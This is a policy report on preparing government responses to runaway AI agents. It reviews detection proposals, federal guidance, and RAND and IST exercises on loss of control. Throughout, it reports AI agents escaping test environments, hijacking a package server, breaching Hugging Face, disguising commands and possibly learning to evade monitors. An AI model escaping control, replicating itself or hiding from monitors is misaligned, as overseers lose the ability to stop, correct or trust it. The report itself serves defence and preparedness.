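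Cutting off a rogue agent's money may be harder if nobody owns the agent. Banks and exchanges can freeze accounts they hold, and Treasury can sanction a foreign hacker. But in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hid where cryptocurrency came from. The court reasoned that nobody could own the programs, so they were not property that Treasury could block. Treasury might face a similar problem with an ownerless agent, although the Justice Department could try to seize the money itself through a forfeiture case.

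Removing files from distribution sites mainly slows new users. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on October 8 and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available, and by early November researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Model weights are larger files, but they can spread the same way. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA weights leaked onto a file-sharing network about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers.

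The remaining option is to protect the targets, but CISA's alert is only advice for private owners. It recommends reducing what is exposed to the internet, patching the riskiest flaws, limiting what each account can do and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot easily move around. Owners can take these steps without knowing which model the attacker uses.

### The Conficker worm

Defenders have faced self-spreading software before without help from its makers. In November 2008, the Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Every day, all the infected machines calculated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those names to control the machines.

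Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm calculated its domain names and started registering them first. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group. It included security companies, academics, domain registry companies, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. When a new version of the worm began choosing from 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, the group persuaded registries around the world to block them.

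The group kept the authors from commanding most of the infected machines, but they could still reach some because newer copies of the worm could pass updates directly to one another. In April 2009, some of these copies received programs that sent spam and advertised fake antivirus software.

Cleaning the machines went much worse. In January 2009, estimates of the number infected ranged from about 9 million to 15 million. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, even though the attackers had abandoned the worm. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

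The US government played a small part. The Department of Homeland Security released a detection tool in March 2009 and later paid for a review of the group's work, in which members complained that the government had participated little. In 2011, Ukrainian police working with the FBI arrested three people in connection with Conficker, but no court appears to have convicted anyone of writing it.

Conficker was easier to contain than an AI agent might be, because its copies all behaved predictably. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that a single patch or detection rule can stop an ordinary worm everywhere, whereas an agent can change its approach when one fails. An agent with its own model also would not need to check a domain for instructions, as Conficker did. If abandoned, it could keep choosing new things to do, while abandoned copies of Conficker could do little more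 than try to spread.

The hardware that large AI models need gives defenders an advantage they did not have against the Conficker worm in 2008. Conficker was well under a megabyte and could run on almost any unpatched Windows PC. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, too much for six of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips to hold. Copying the weights would take over an hour on a gigabit connection, which might give someone time to notice.

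Smaller models weaken this advantage. Compressed in the same way, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from Palisade's demonstration would take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on some gaming PCs, though compression can make a model less capable. An agent could also run its model on one powerful server and use it to control many ordinary PCs, but shutting down that server would disable all of them.

### What the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes

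*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers this more difficult future case. Ee, Rosen and colleagues describe AI systems that could run complex hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human direction, at the level of a top criminal group. They estimate that such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if past rates of progress continue. They do not expect the earliest ones to escape control, because a rogue system would have to support itself while many people tried to shut it down.

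Their plan is to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, strengthen likely targets, detect the agents and disrupt them. Slowing the spread can do little about models already public. To help with the response, they propose standard procedures for incidents involving autonomous systems and shared reporting of unusual agent behaviour. They also want better customer checks to limit agents' access to computing power and money, and direct support for organisations such as utilities and healthcare providers that cannot afford strong defences. They acknowledge that these measures are largely untested.

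A second IAPS study, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues published in May, concentrates on detection. It recommends:

- Identifiers that agents would present when they contact critical infrastructure. A malicious agent has no reason to carry one honestly, so these would help most if operators blocked or closely watched traffic without them.
- AI tools that sort security alerts, so that analysts see the most serious ones first.
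- Decoy systems that attract agents and record what they do.
- A standard format for companies to warn one another about dangerous agents.
- An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where AI companies, cloud providers and others would combine their information and coordinate disruption.

Decoys have the best supporting evidence so far. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, captured records from the agents that were stealing API keys, which helped the company disrupt the campaign and warn customers. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* describes another agent, apparently autonomous, that took 94 actions on a decoy in under 13 minutes. But decoys catch only agents that come across them, and future agents may be more careful.

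The exchange would resemble a permanent Conficker Working Group. It could help a cloud provider and a victim discover that they were seeing parts of the same attack. It would have less information if an agent ran on private hardware, because neither an AI company nor a cloud provider would see the model running.

### Do open weights make a response impossible?

Open-weight models may make rogue agents harder to stop because released weights cannot be recalled. Once attackers have the weights, they can remove the safeguards and run the model in private. AISI describes the result as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Even if responders shut down every copy they know about, someone can start another the next day. Restricting later releases would not affect models that are already public.

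The opposing case is that responders can still act, but hosts and defenders must do more of the work. CISA says that agentic frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same vulnerabilities as earlier attackers. Patching a flaw therefore protects a server against an open-weight agent that relies on it, and a cloud provider can turn off an open-weight model as easily as a closed one.

Speed is the main problem with relying on defenders. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline "can still take an hour". He recommends removing every service, plug-in and long-lived password that an organisation doesn't need. CISA recommends choosing people in advance who can take approved and tested containment steps during an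 attack, which is probably the easiest way to save most of that hour.

Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face relied on one, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July breach, and no company can withdraw such a model during an investigation. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Low prices also help defenders, especially small organisations that cannot pay for the leading closed models.

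The benefits are uneven, though. A large company can use a model to find its own flaws and fix them within days, while a small hospital may have nobody to install the patches. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by a few months, which gives defenders with access to the closed models a head start. But the Conficker worm infected millions of machines even though a patch was available before it appeared.

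The second view is closer to the truth for the attacks seen in 2026, because most of them still relied on identifiable people, hosts or companies selling access to models. It would apply much less well to an agent that carried its own model and had no operator. Responders could probably still limit the damage by protecting important targets and shutting down the servers they found, but they could not be confident that they had removed every copy.

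## What the 2025 AI Action Plan promised and what has been delivered

In July 2025 the Trump administration promised to prepare the government for AI incidents, and by December 2026 it had partly kept that promise. NIST, NSA and CISA have published advice for developers whose agents break out of tests, and Treasury and CISA run a new clearinghouse for software flaws. But a promised centre for sharing information about AI threats does not appear to have opened, and CISA does not appear to have revised the playbooks that federal agencies follow in a cyber incident.

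### The plan's incident measures

The White House (2025) released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its incident measures appear under two headings, critical infrastructure cybersecurity and federal capacity for AI incident response. The plan's premise is that AI systems will sometimes fail and that planning can limit the damage to critical services. It calls for including AI incidents in "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" for government and business (quoted in MeriTalk).

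All of these measures are recommendations. The plan sets no deadlines for them and gives no agency new legal powers.

| Measure | Responsible agency in the plan | What exists by December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Talks, as of February 2026 | The centre itself |
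| Guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | CISA's November alert on AI hacking tools, and its part in the October Key Practices | Advice for victims of an agent that nobody directed |
| Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities | Federal agencies generally, with the Pentagon, Homeland Security and ODNI to encourage it | Older disclosure channels, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | A known channel specifically for flaws in AI systems |
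| AI in the standards, frameworks, best practices and equipment of response teams | NIST, including CAISI | The Key Practices, a workshop report and a road map | A revised SP 800-61, and any sign of the equipment |
| AI in CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks | No lead named, though the playbooks are CISA's | No public revision | The AI steps, and a duty to consult CAISI |

The equipment in the fourth row includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear that responders take to a victim's site.

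### The sharing centre

Companies in an industry often pool information about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), as banks and hospitals have done for years. The AI centre would be the first not tied to one sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would share information about threats to AI security across all critical infrastructure.

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said the centre was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the same audience the administration wanted "to get that relationship right" with the industry. Neither CISA nor Homeland Security appears to have announced the centre's opening since.

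A working centre might have helped in July. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's package server in its records, and OpenAI knew that its agents had been misusing that server. An analyst with both pieces of information could have connected them in less than the nine days it took. But both companies would have had to share this information during the incident, and OpenAI had not told the public about its earlier trouble with the server.

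Companies worry about the legal risk of sharing threat information. In July 2026 CISA created ANCHOR-CI, a set of councils where infrastructure owners and officials can discuss threats of any kind. Edwards (2026) reports in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that it builds on an older advisory council. But ANCHOR-CI's charter leaves out the older council's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An AI centre would have the same difficulty whenever the 2015 information-sharing act lapses.

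The centre also needs an agency with enough influence to set it up. CISA has been absent from public discussions of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Another option is to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommends this, partly because it would give AI companies access to more federal services.

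### CISA's playbooks

In November 2021, CISA published its incident and vulnerability response playbooks, which set out the steps for civilian federal agencies to handle an intrusion or an urgent software flaw. The Action Plan would add considerations for AI systems to these playbooks and require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI. CISA's collaboration playbook for AI companies is a separate document and came out six months before the plan.

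The 2021 steps would still help an agency that found an AI agent on its network, since it would still need to isolate machines and reset passwords. But they don't include an instruction to call CAISI, whose staff test AI models and might recognise how one was behaving. Agencies could already use that instruction, given the attacks in CISA's November alert.

### Does Gold Eagle fill the gap?

Treasury's clearinghouse, which the White House calls Gold Eagle, launched in July 2026 under Executive Order 14409. It is meant to help defenders, who now receive more reports of software flaws than they can check because of advanced models. A White House official said Gold Eagle would keep companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, and have engineers from industry and government decide which to fix first (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

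CISA helps run Gold Eagle. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the system sorts incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then go into VINCE, the platform CISA already used to tell software makers about flaws.

Gold Eagle partly overlaps with the plan's measure on sharing vulnerabilities. The measure covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, such as a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, while Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds, mostly in ordinary software. A bug in a program that runs AI models could fall under both.

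Gold Eagle overlaps less with the sharing centre, which would circulate information about attacks and attackers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that companies should still report an active incident through the existing channels. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in a package server, Gold Eagle could help the server's maker and its other customers fix the flaw, but it would not show them where the agent had gone.

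### The October 2026 Key Practices

The October 16 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented it as progress on the Action Plan. The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. The table summarises them from accounts in the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

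| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and send their network traffic through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Staff and organisation | Hold drills, score incidents by severity, bring in outside auditors, and assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, then watch the model, the software around it, its machine and the network |
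| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Test the monitors by attacking them, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep the weights, test environments and logs that investigators will need |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Repair and test the controls before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target |
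| Report | 9. Government | Make any legally required reports, then share more voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Release details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Under the first practice, developers should build their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped through the company's package server.

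The agencies also advise guarding against an agent copying its model's weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. An agent that did both could keep running after its operator had ended the test, so this advice is the most relevant to self-replication.

For detection, the agencies suggest "canaries", planted items that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they also warn developers against relying only on AI to monitor AI. Following that advice would be a big change for leading companies. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that these companies rely almost entirely on AI for monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read.

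### Shutdown, evidence and restarting

Developers should decide before a test what will make them stop it. The agencies' list of reasons to stop includes unintended activity, failed controls, and a monitor that goes down or shows signs of tampering. If any of these occurs, the affected runs should stop automatically. A policy like this would probably have ended OpenAI's hacking test on June 27.

After a shutdown, the developer should check similar agents for the same behaviour, rebuild the environment and look for anything that would let an agent back in, such as altered code or a hidden communication channel. OpenAI missed a running version of its research model until July 29, which supports the advice to check similar agents.

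Investigators need the exact version of the model that misbehaved, so developers should preserve its weights and intermediate saved versions. They should also keep time-stamped logs that an agent cannot alter, including records of actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI used for cross-checking should come from a different model family. METR found that some transcripts showed false commands, which is a good reason to take all of these precautions. The records may contain private information, so the National Law Review advises companies to decide before an incident how to reconcile keeping them with their privacy and retention rules.

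The strictest advice is about restarting. Developers should rebuild from versions they have verified, fix or report the flaws the agent used, and confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work. They should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the remaining risk. Before its July restart, OpenAI blocked only the escape routes it knew about. A replay would have tested only those routes, so by itself it might not have prevented the next escape.

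If the incident happened during training, a careless restart could also teach the model to escape again, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Penalising only the escapes that monitors catch could teach it to avoid being caught. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", designing the restart to avoid both results, but the published accounts do not include a method for doing this. Finding one may be partly an unsolved research problem.

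### Who receives the reports

Legally required reports go to CISA and law enforcement, while voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses go to CAISSI and NSA.

These voluntary reports have one clear advantage over the state laws: they can cover a control incident that has harmed no one. The state laws mostly apply only after deaths, injuries or very large losses. If the agencies had had such a channel in June, the takeover of OpenAI's package server that month would have qualified as a control incident two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

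However, the split between agencies could leave CISA, the agency that helps victims, unaware of an escape. Until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, a developer could follow the guidance by telling only CAISI and NSA. PPD-41's rule that agencies notify one another should correct this if the escape counts as a cyber incident, but adding CISA to the voluntary channel would be simpler.

A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

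### NIST's workshop and its incident-handling guide

The Key Practices grew partly out of a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, NIST officials Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction.

A runaway system would normally belong to the second kind. The May working definition covers deliberate misuse, so it would include an agent that someone launched to spread, which the Key Practices exclude. But it also requires harm, so an agent that copied itself to another country without causing any might not be an AI incident under that definition, though it would be a control incident under the October document. NIST will need to reconcile the two.

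NIST summarised the views of the workshop's more than 400 participants in Internal Report 8621. Some of the problems they raised would make a breakout harder to investigate. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so responders may be unable to reproduce what happened, as ExecutiveGov reports. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, devices and logins, and may miss a change in a model's goals. Participants also wanted contracts to state which vendor must notify whom, since one agent may depend on a model developer, a cloud provider and several other companies.

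The report, as quoted by MeriTalk, concludes that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. NIST therefore plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to handling cyber incidents. Organisations of all kinds use the guide, so a revision would reach hospitals, universities and cloud companies that are unlikely to read guidance for AI laboratories.

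NIST finished the current version of 800-61, Revision 3, in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. Nelson (2026) told the workshop in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that it covers cybersecurity incidents. NIST is considering two parts for the update. The part on misuse and malfunction would help most with a runaway system, but NIST describes it only as possible.

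NIST also plans to adapt its guidance on keeping logs, set up a community of interest on AI incidents, and have a group in its AI consortium study how to monitor and contain agents. It has set no deadlines for any of this. The latest revision of SP 800-61 came 13 years after the previous one, which dated from 2012. The next should be quicker given the year's events, but it could easily come too late for the next breakout.

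### How well the Key Practices fit a runaway system

The agencies intended the document to be narrow. CISA says it covers agents in training and evaluation, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", and NIST calls it a voluntary document to support the frontier industry. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Training and evaluation are a reasonable place to start because the best documented breakouts of 2026 began in tests run by a few large companies.

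The Mitiga co-founder objects in TechRadar that the document is not addressed to the organisations those agents reached, because they were not training or evaluating an agent themselves. He adds that its monitoring advice leaves out identity records, which show what an agent did with a login or access key inside somebody else's system. Its advice to developers on revoking credentials also covers only those "under the organization's control", so the victim has to find and cancel its own. Mitiga sells cloud security, but the last two points follow from how the 2026 agents used stolen credentials.

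Victims would probably benefit most from the eighth practice, under which the developer should notify them and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. OpenAI's transcripts would have made Hugging Face's response much easier. A victim can insist on this only if a contract or another law gives it the right.

The practices may become less voluntary. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which is the central question in a negligence suit. Insurers and customers may also ask about them. These pressures give large companies a reason to follow the practices but would have little effect on someone running a downloaded model at home.

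The Key Practices deal well with only the first of the five cases, in which the model is still on the developer's machines. Nearly every step in the response stage requires the developer to be able to reach the agent. After a copy has escaped to a foreign server, the developer can still pause its other agents and preserve evidence, but it cannot shut that copy down.

### Which agency stops a system that its operator cannot?

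None of these documents appears to name an agency responsible for stopping a runaway AI agent. The Action Plan assigns agencies to write standards, issue guidance and share information. Gold Eagle's managers coordinate software repairs. NIST's road map lists future guidance, and published accounts of the Key Practices describe no point at which the job of stopping an agent passes from the developer to the government. CISA, CAISSI and NSA would receive reports about the agent, but this gives them no new power over the machines running it.

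In fairness to NIST, it writes voluntary guidance and cannot give the FBI or CISA new duties. It could still add a step to the Key Practices that tells developers whom to call as soon as a shutdown fails. The White House would have to decide who must answer that call, which it could do by amending PPD-41 or finishing the national response plan that CISA left in draft.

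## What exercises and planning studies found missing

People who had rehearsed or planned for an AI emergency knew about many of the gaps before the 2026 breakouts exposed them. They found that the government had no detailed response plan, no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes an emergency, and little ability to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly. They disagreed about whether the developer or the government should lead.

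### CISA's 2024 tabletop exercise

In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined crisis without touching real systems. More than 50 AI experts attended the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Participants came from the FBI, NSA, ODNI, the Defense and Justice Departments, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.

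AI was the target in this exercise, not the source of the harm. Participants practised working together and sharing information after "a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system". An executive at Palo Alto Networks, which took part, described it as simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system". CISA planned a second exercise for later that year with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure. The playbook that came out of this work also focuses on attacks against AI.

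The exercise shows that agencies and companies had practised together, but not how well they would perform in a real incident. CISA's announcement lists no mistakes or missing powers. Of the four companies whose agents broke out in 2026, it names only OpenAI.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

The research organisation RAND rehearsed the opposite case, with AI as the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour run needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

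At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attack was carried out by autonomous AI agents whose goals are unknown, and that the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories.

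Fifty people played: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one current or former official and 11 analysts. RAND invited serving officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments, and the intelligence agencies. That list does not name Homeland Security or Justice, which would lead most of the work under PPD-41, although both have offices in the intelligence community.

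### Why attribution split the players

The players disagreed about how to respond because the right response to one suspect would undermine the response to another. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

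All four groups wanted a faster way to find out who or what was behind an AI attack. In a real incident, the answer would determine which legal powers the government could use, since the FBI needs a suspected crime to get a warrant and the NSA generally needs a foreign target.

The scenario gave the players the answer after a week. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though it had all of the agents' records. Better forensic tools might shorten such a delay, and so might having an official call every large developer on the first day and ask it to check for loose agents.

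### Which capabilities the players lacked

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but doubted the government could. The players did not know which vehicles, robots and control systems were most at risk, so they used Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors as a rough guide to what to unplug. They also expected to need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run these machines.

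Smith and colleagues report several other things the players wanted:

- A team that could quickly capture and study a copy of the AI. Most people with the right skills work for AI companies, so some players suggested a partnership with them.
- A way to attack the AI. Ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- Backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and healthcare.
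- Communications that would still work if the AI had compromised ordinary networks. Only one group raised this.
- A plan, written before the crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

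The RAND exercise is good evidence of what experienced people would ask for in a crisis, but it does not show that what they asked for would work. Nobody tried to obtain a warrant, call a cloud provider or remove a copy. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but RAND had written a scenario in which the agents were already everywhere. RAND planned later runs in which players might have some of the missing capabilities, which should better test whether those capabilities help.

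In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran two exercises that were closer to the 2026 breakouts. Both involved a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. IST concluded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The article gives no details of the players or their decisions, so the exercises alone are weak evidence, but the real incidents support the conclusion. IST found that in all the incidents it reviewed at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

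### RAND's plan for loss of control incidents

RAND published a broader set of proposals on July 30, 2025, a week after the AI Action Plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Gruetzemacher uses a narrower definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face breach could arguably meet RAND's definition but not his, because OpenAI could end it by stopping its test runs.

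Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies had not agreed on the warning signs. Detection depended mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking. A model might also behave differently in a test than in real use. Companies' safety policies had no consistent approach to escalating problems to people with more authority.

The table sorts the study's main proposals by who would carry them out.

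| Stage | Governments | AI developers | Both, or with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share more information and track computing power | Improve tests for warning signs, with outside researchers | Agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting an incident |
| Escalation | Consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who report concerns | Write clear escalation procedures and rehearse them | Coordinate across industries and countries |
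| Containment | Strengthen the security of model weights and important algorithms | Prepare fast and flexible ways to contain a system | Research containment and improve safety practices |

Most of the government's work here is learning of incidents and making them less likely. The developer is mainly responsible for containing the system. That makes sense while the model is on the developer's machines, but Somani and colleagues themselves warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They add that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that open-weight models are hard to monitor.

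The most practical finding from the exercises and planning studies is that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. After the June 27 alert, the on-call staff decided to continue OpenAI's test, a choice that a written rule might not have left to them.

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has since proposed warning levels up to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the agents had moved from test environments into real systems and several warning signs pointed the same way. A common scale would make incidents easier to compare, but someone still has to decide which level obliges a developer to call the government and who in the government should take the call.

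Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI developers are building emergency brakes, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Should the developer or the government lead?

An earlier study, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), gave the federal government a much larger role. It examined how well the government could detect and respond to three hypothetical scenarios: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of an open-weight model to make a biological weapon.

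In the loss of control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research tenfold. Tests suggest the system may soon be able to hack its way out, but the company's leaders refuse to slow down because they fear a less careful competitor will overtake them. The system designs more and more of the security meant to contain it. Some employees are worried but do not know whom in the government to tell.

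Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together within 48 hours of detecting the danger. They expect the government would probably nationalise such work later. To prepare the government, they propose an AI emergency unit, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors based inside AI companies, regular drills, and a clearer division of responsibilities among agencies.

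One of their more modest proposals is regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the top three to five developers. In an interview in June 2026, an official could have learned of the OpenAI agents' May escape weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The 48-hour plan has a legal problem because the government has no clear general power to halt a company's work on a model. The plan also focuses on the period before an escape. Nobody played out the scenarios in an exercise, and the study presents them as plausible illustrations, not predictions.

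Gruetzemacher starts later, when a system is already out of control, and divides the response by type of incident. In an "adversarial" incident, the AI deliberately undermines human control, so he recommends planned steps of increasing severity that officials authorise one at a time. In an "accidental" incident, the danger comes from how systems interact, for example when many agents begin to coordinate faster than people can supervise them. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for these incidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast.

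His measures come in three classes of severity:

| Class | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Network shutdowns and cutting off computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and national limits on networks and computing |
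| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

The two types can be hard to tell apart. The Hugging Face breach looked accidental in his sense because hundreds of agents coordinated without anyone planning it, but some also disguised their commands. The breach would not meet his definition of loss of control, though some of his Class 0 measures would have suited it.

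He also distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from what he calls threat neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone turns the systems back on. OpenAI's failed restart in July supports the distinction.

All three studies recommend that governments and companies plan before an emergency and coordinate internationally. Two of them, by Somani and colleagues at RAND and by Wasil and colleagues, also call for rehearsals and better protection of model weights. The three differ on who should lead. Somani and colleagues would make developers mainly responsible for containment, Wasil and colleagues want the government to step in before an escape, and Gruetzemacher would have automatic controls act first in accidental cases and national security officials authorise the response in adversarial ones.

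These approaches suit different stages of an incident. A developer or an automatic control can act fastest while the model is still on the developer's machines, but the government has to coordinate the response once copies are running elsewhere. None of the studies' main recommendations names the US agency that should coordinate that response.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence because the authors did not work separately. Gruetzemacher extends RAND's work, and he reviewed a RAND study by Michael Vermeer, who helped write the report on the robot exercise. The wider evidence is also limited. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of existing legal and policy measures as uncertain and uses a survey of 24 experts to identify the most promising ones.

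### If a rogue AI had spread worldwide

The extreme case is a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens people on a huge scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which means detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. Buildings would shield many computers, so nobody can be sure how much it would achieve. It could cripple the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a war.
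- A global internet shutdown. The internet has no single off switch, and much of its equipment is abroad or in private hands. A shutdown would also disrupt the services that people and responders rely on. Even if it stopped the AI from spreading, someone would still have to remove the existing copies.
- Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. These remain speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

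Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be a reliable solution, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. His study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever responders know which machines to target. The study therefore offers little guidance on handling a few copies on rented servers, but it gives a strong reason to remove them while there are only a few.

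### Does planning for the extreme case waste effort?

CISA is short of staff, and criminals are already using AI agents to attack hospitals, companies and government offices. Planning for an AI that seizes factories would take staff time away from work such as helping a water company patch its computers. None of the 2026 breakouts came close to the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, so officials could reasonably put ordinary cyber resilience first.

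Much of the preparation is the same whatever the cause, however. The players in the robot exercise looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was behind the attack. One that Smith and colleagues list is stronger cyber defences for critical infrastructure, which in their scenario included water and power systems. A utility that can run its pumps by hand is better prepared for a rogue AI, a foreign hacker or a software fault. Hospitals would also cope better with an emergency shutdown or a cut cable if they could work without the internet.

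Gruetzemacher adds that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) argues that uncertainty about the most serious risks calls for greater awareness among policymakers and the ability to respond quickly.

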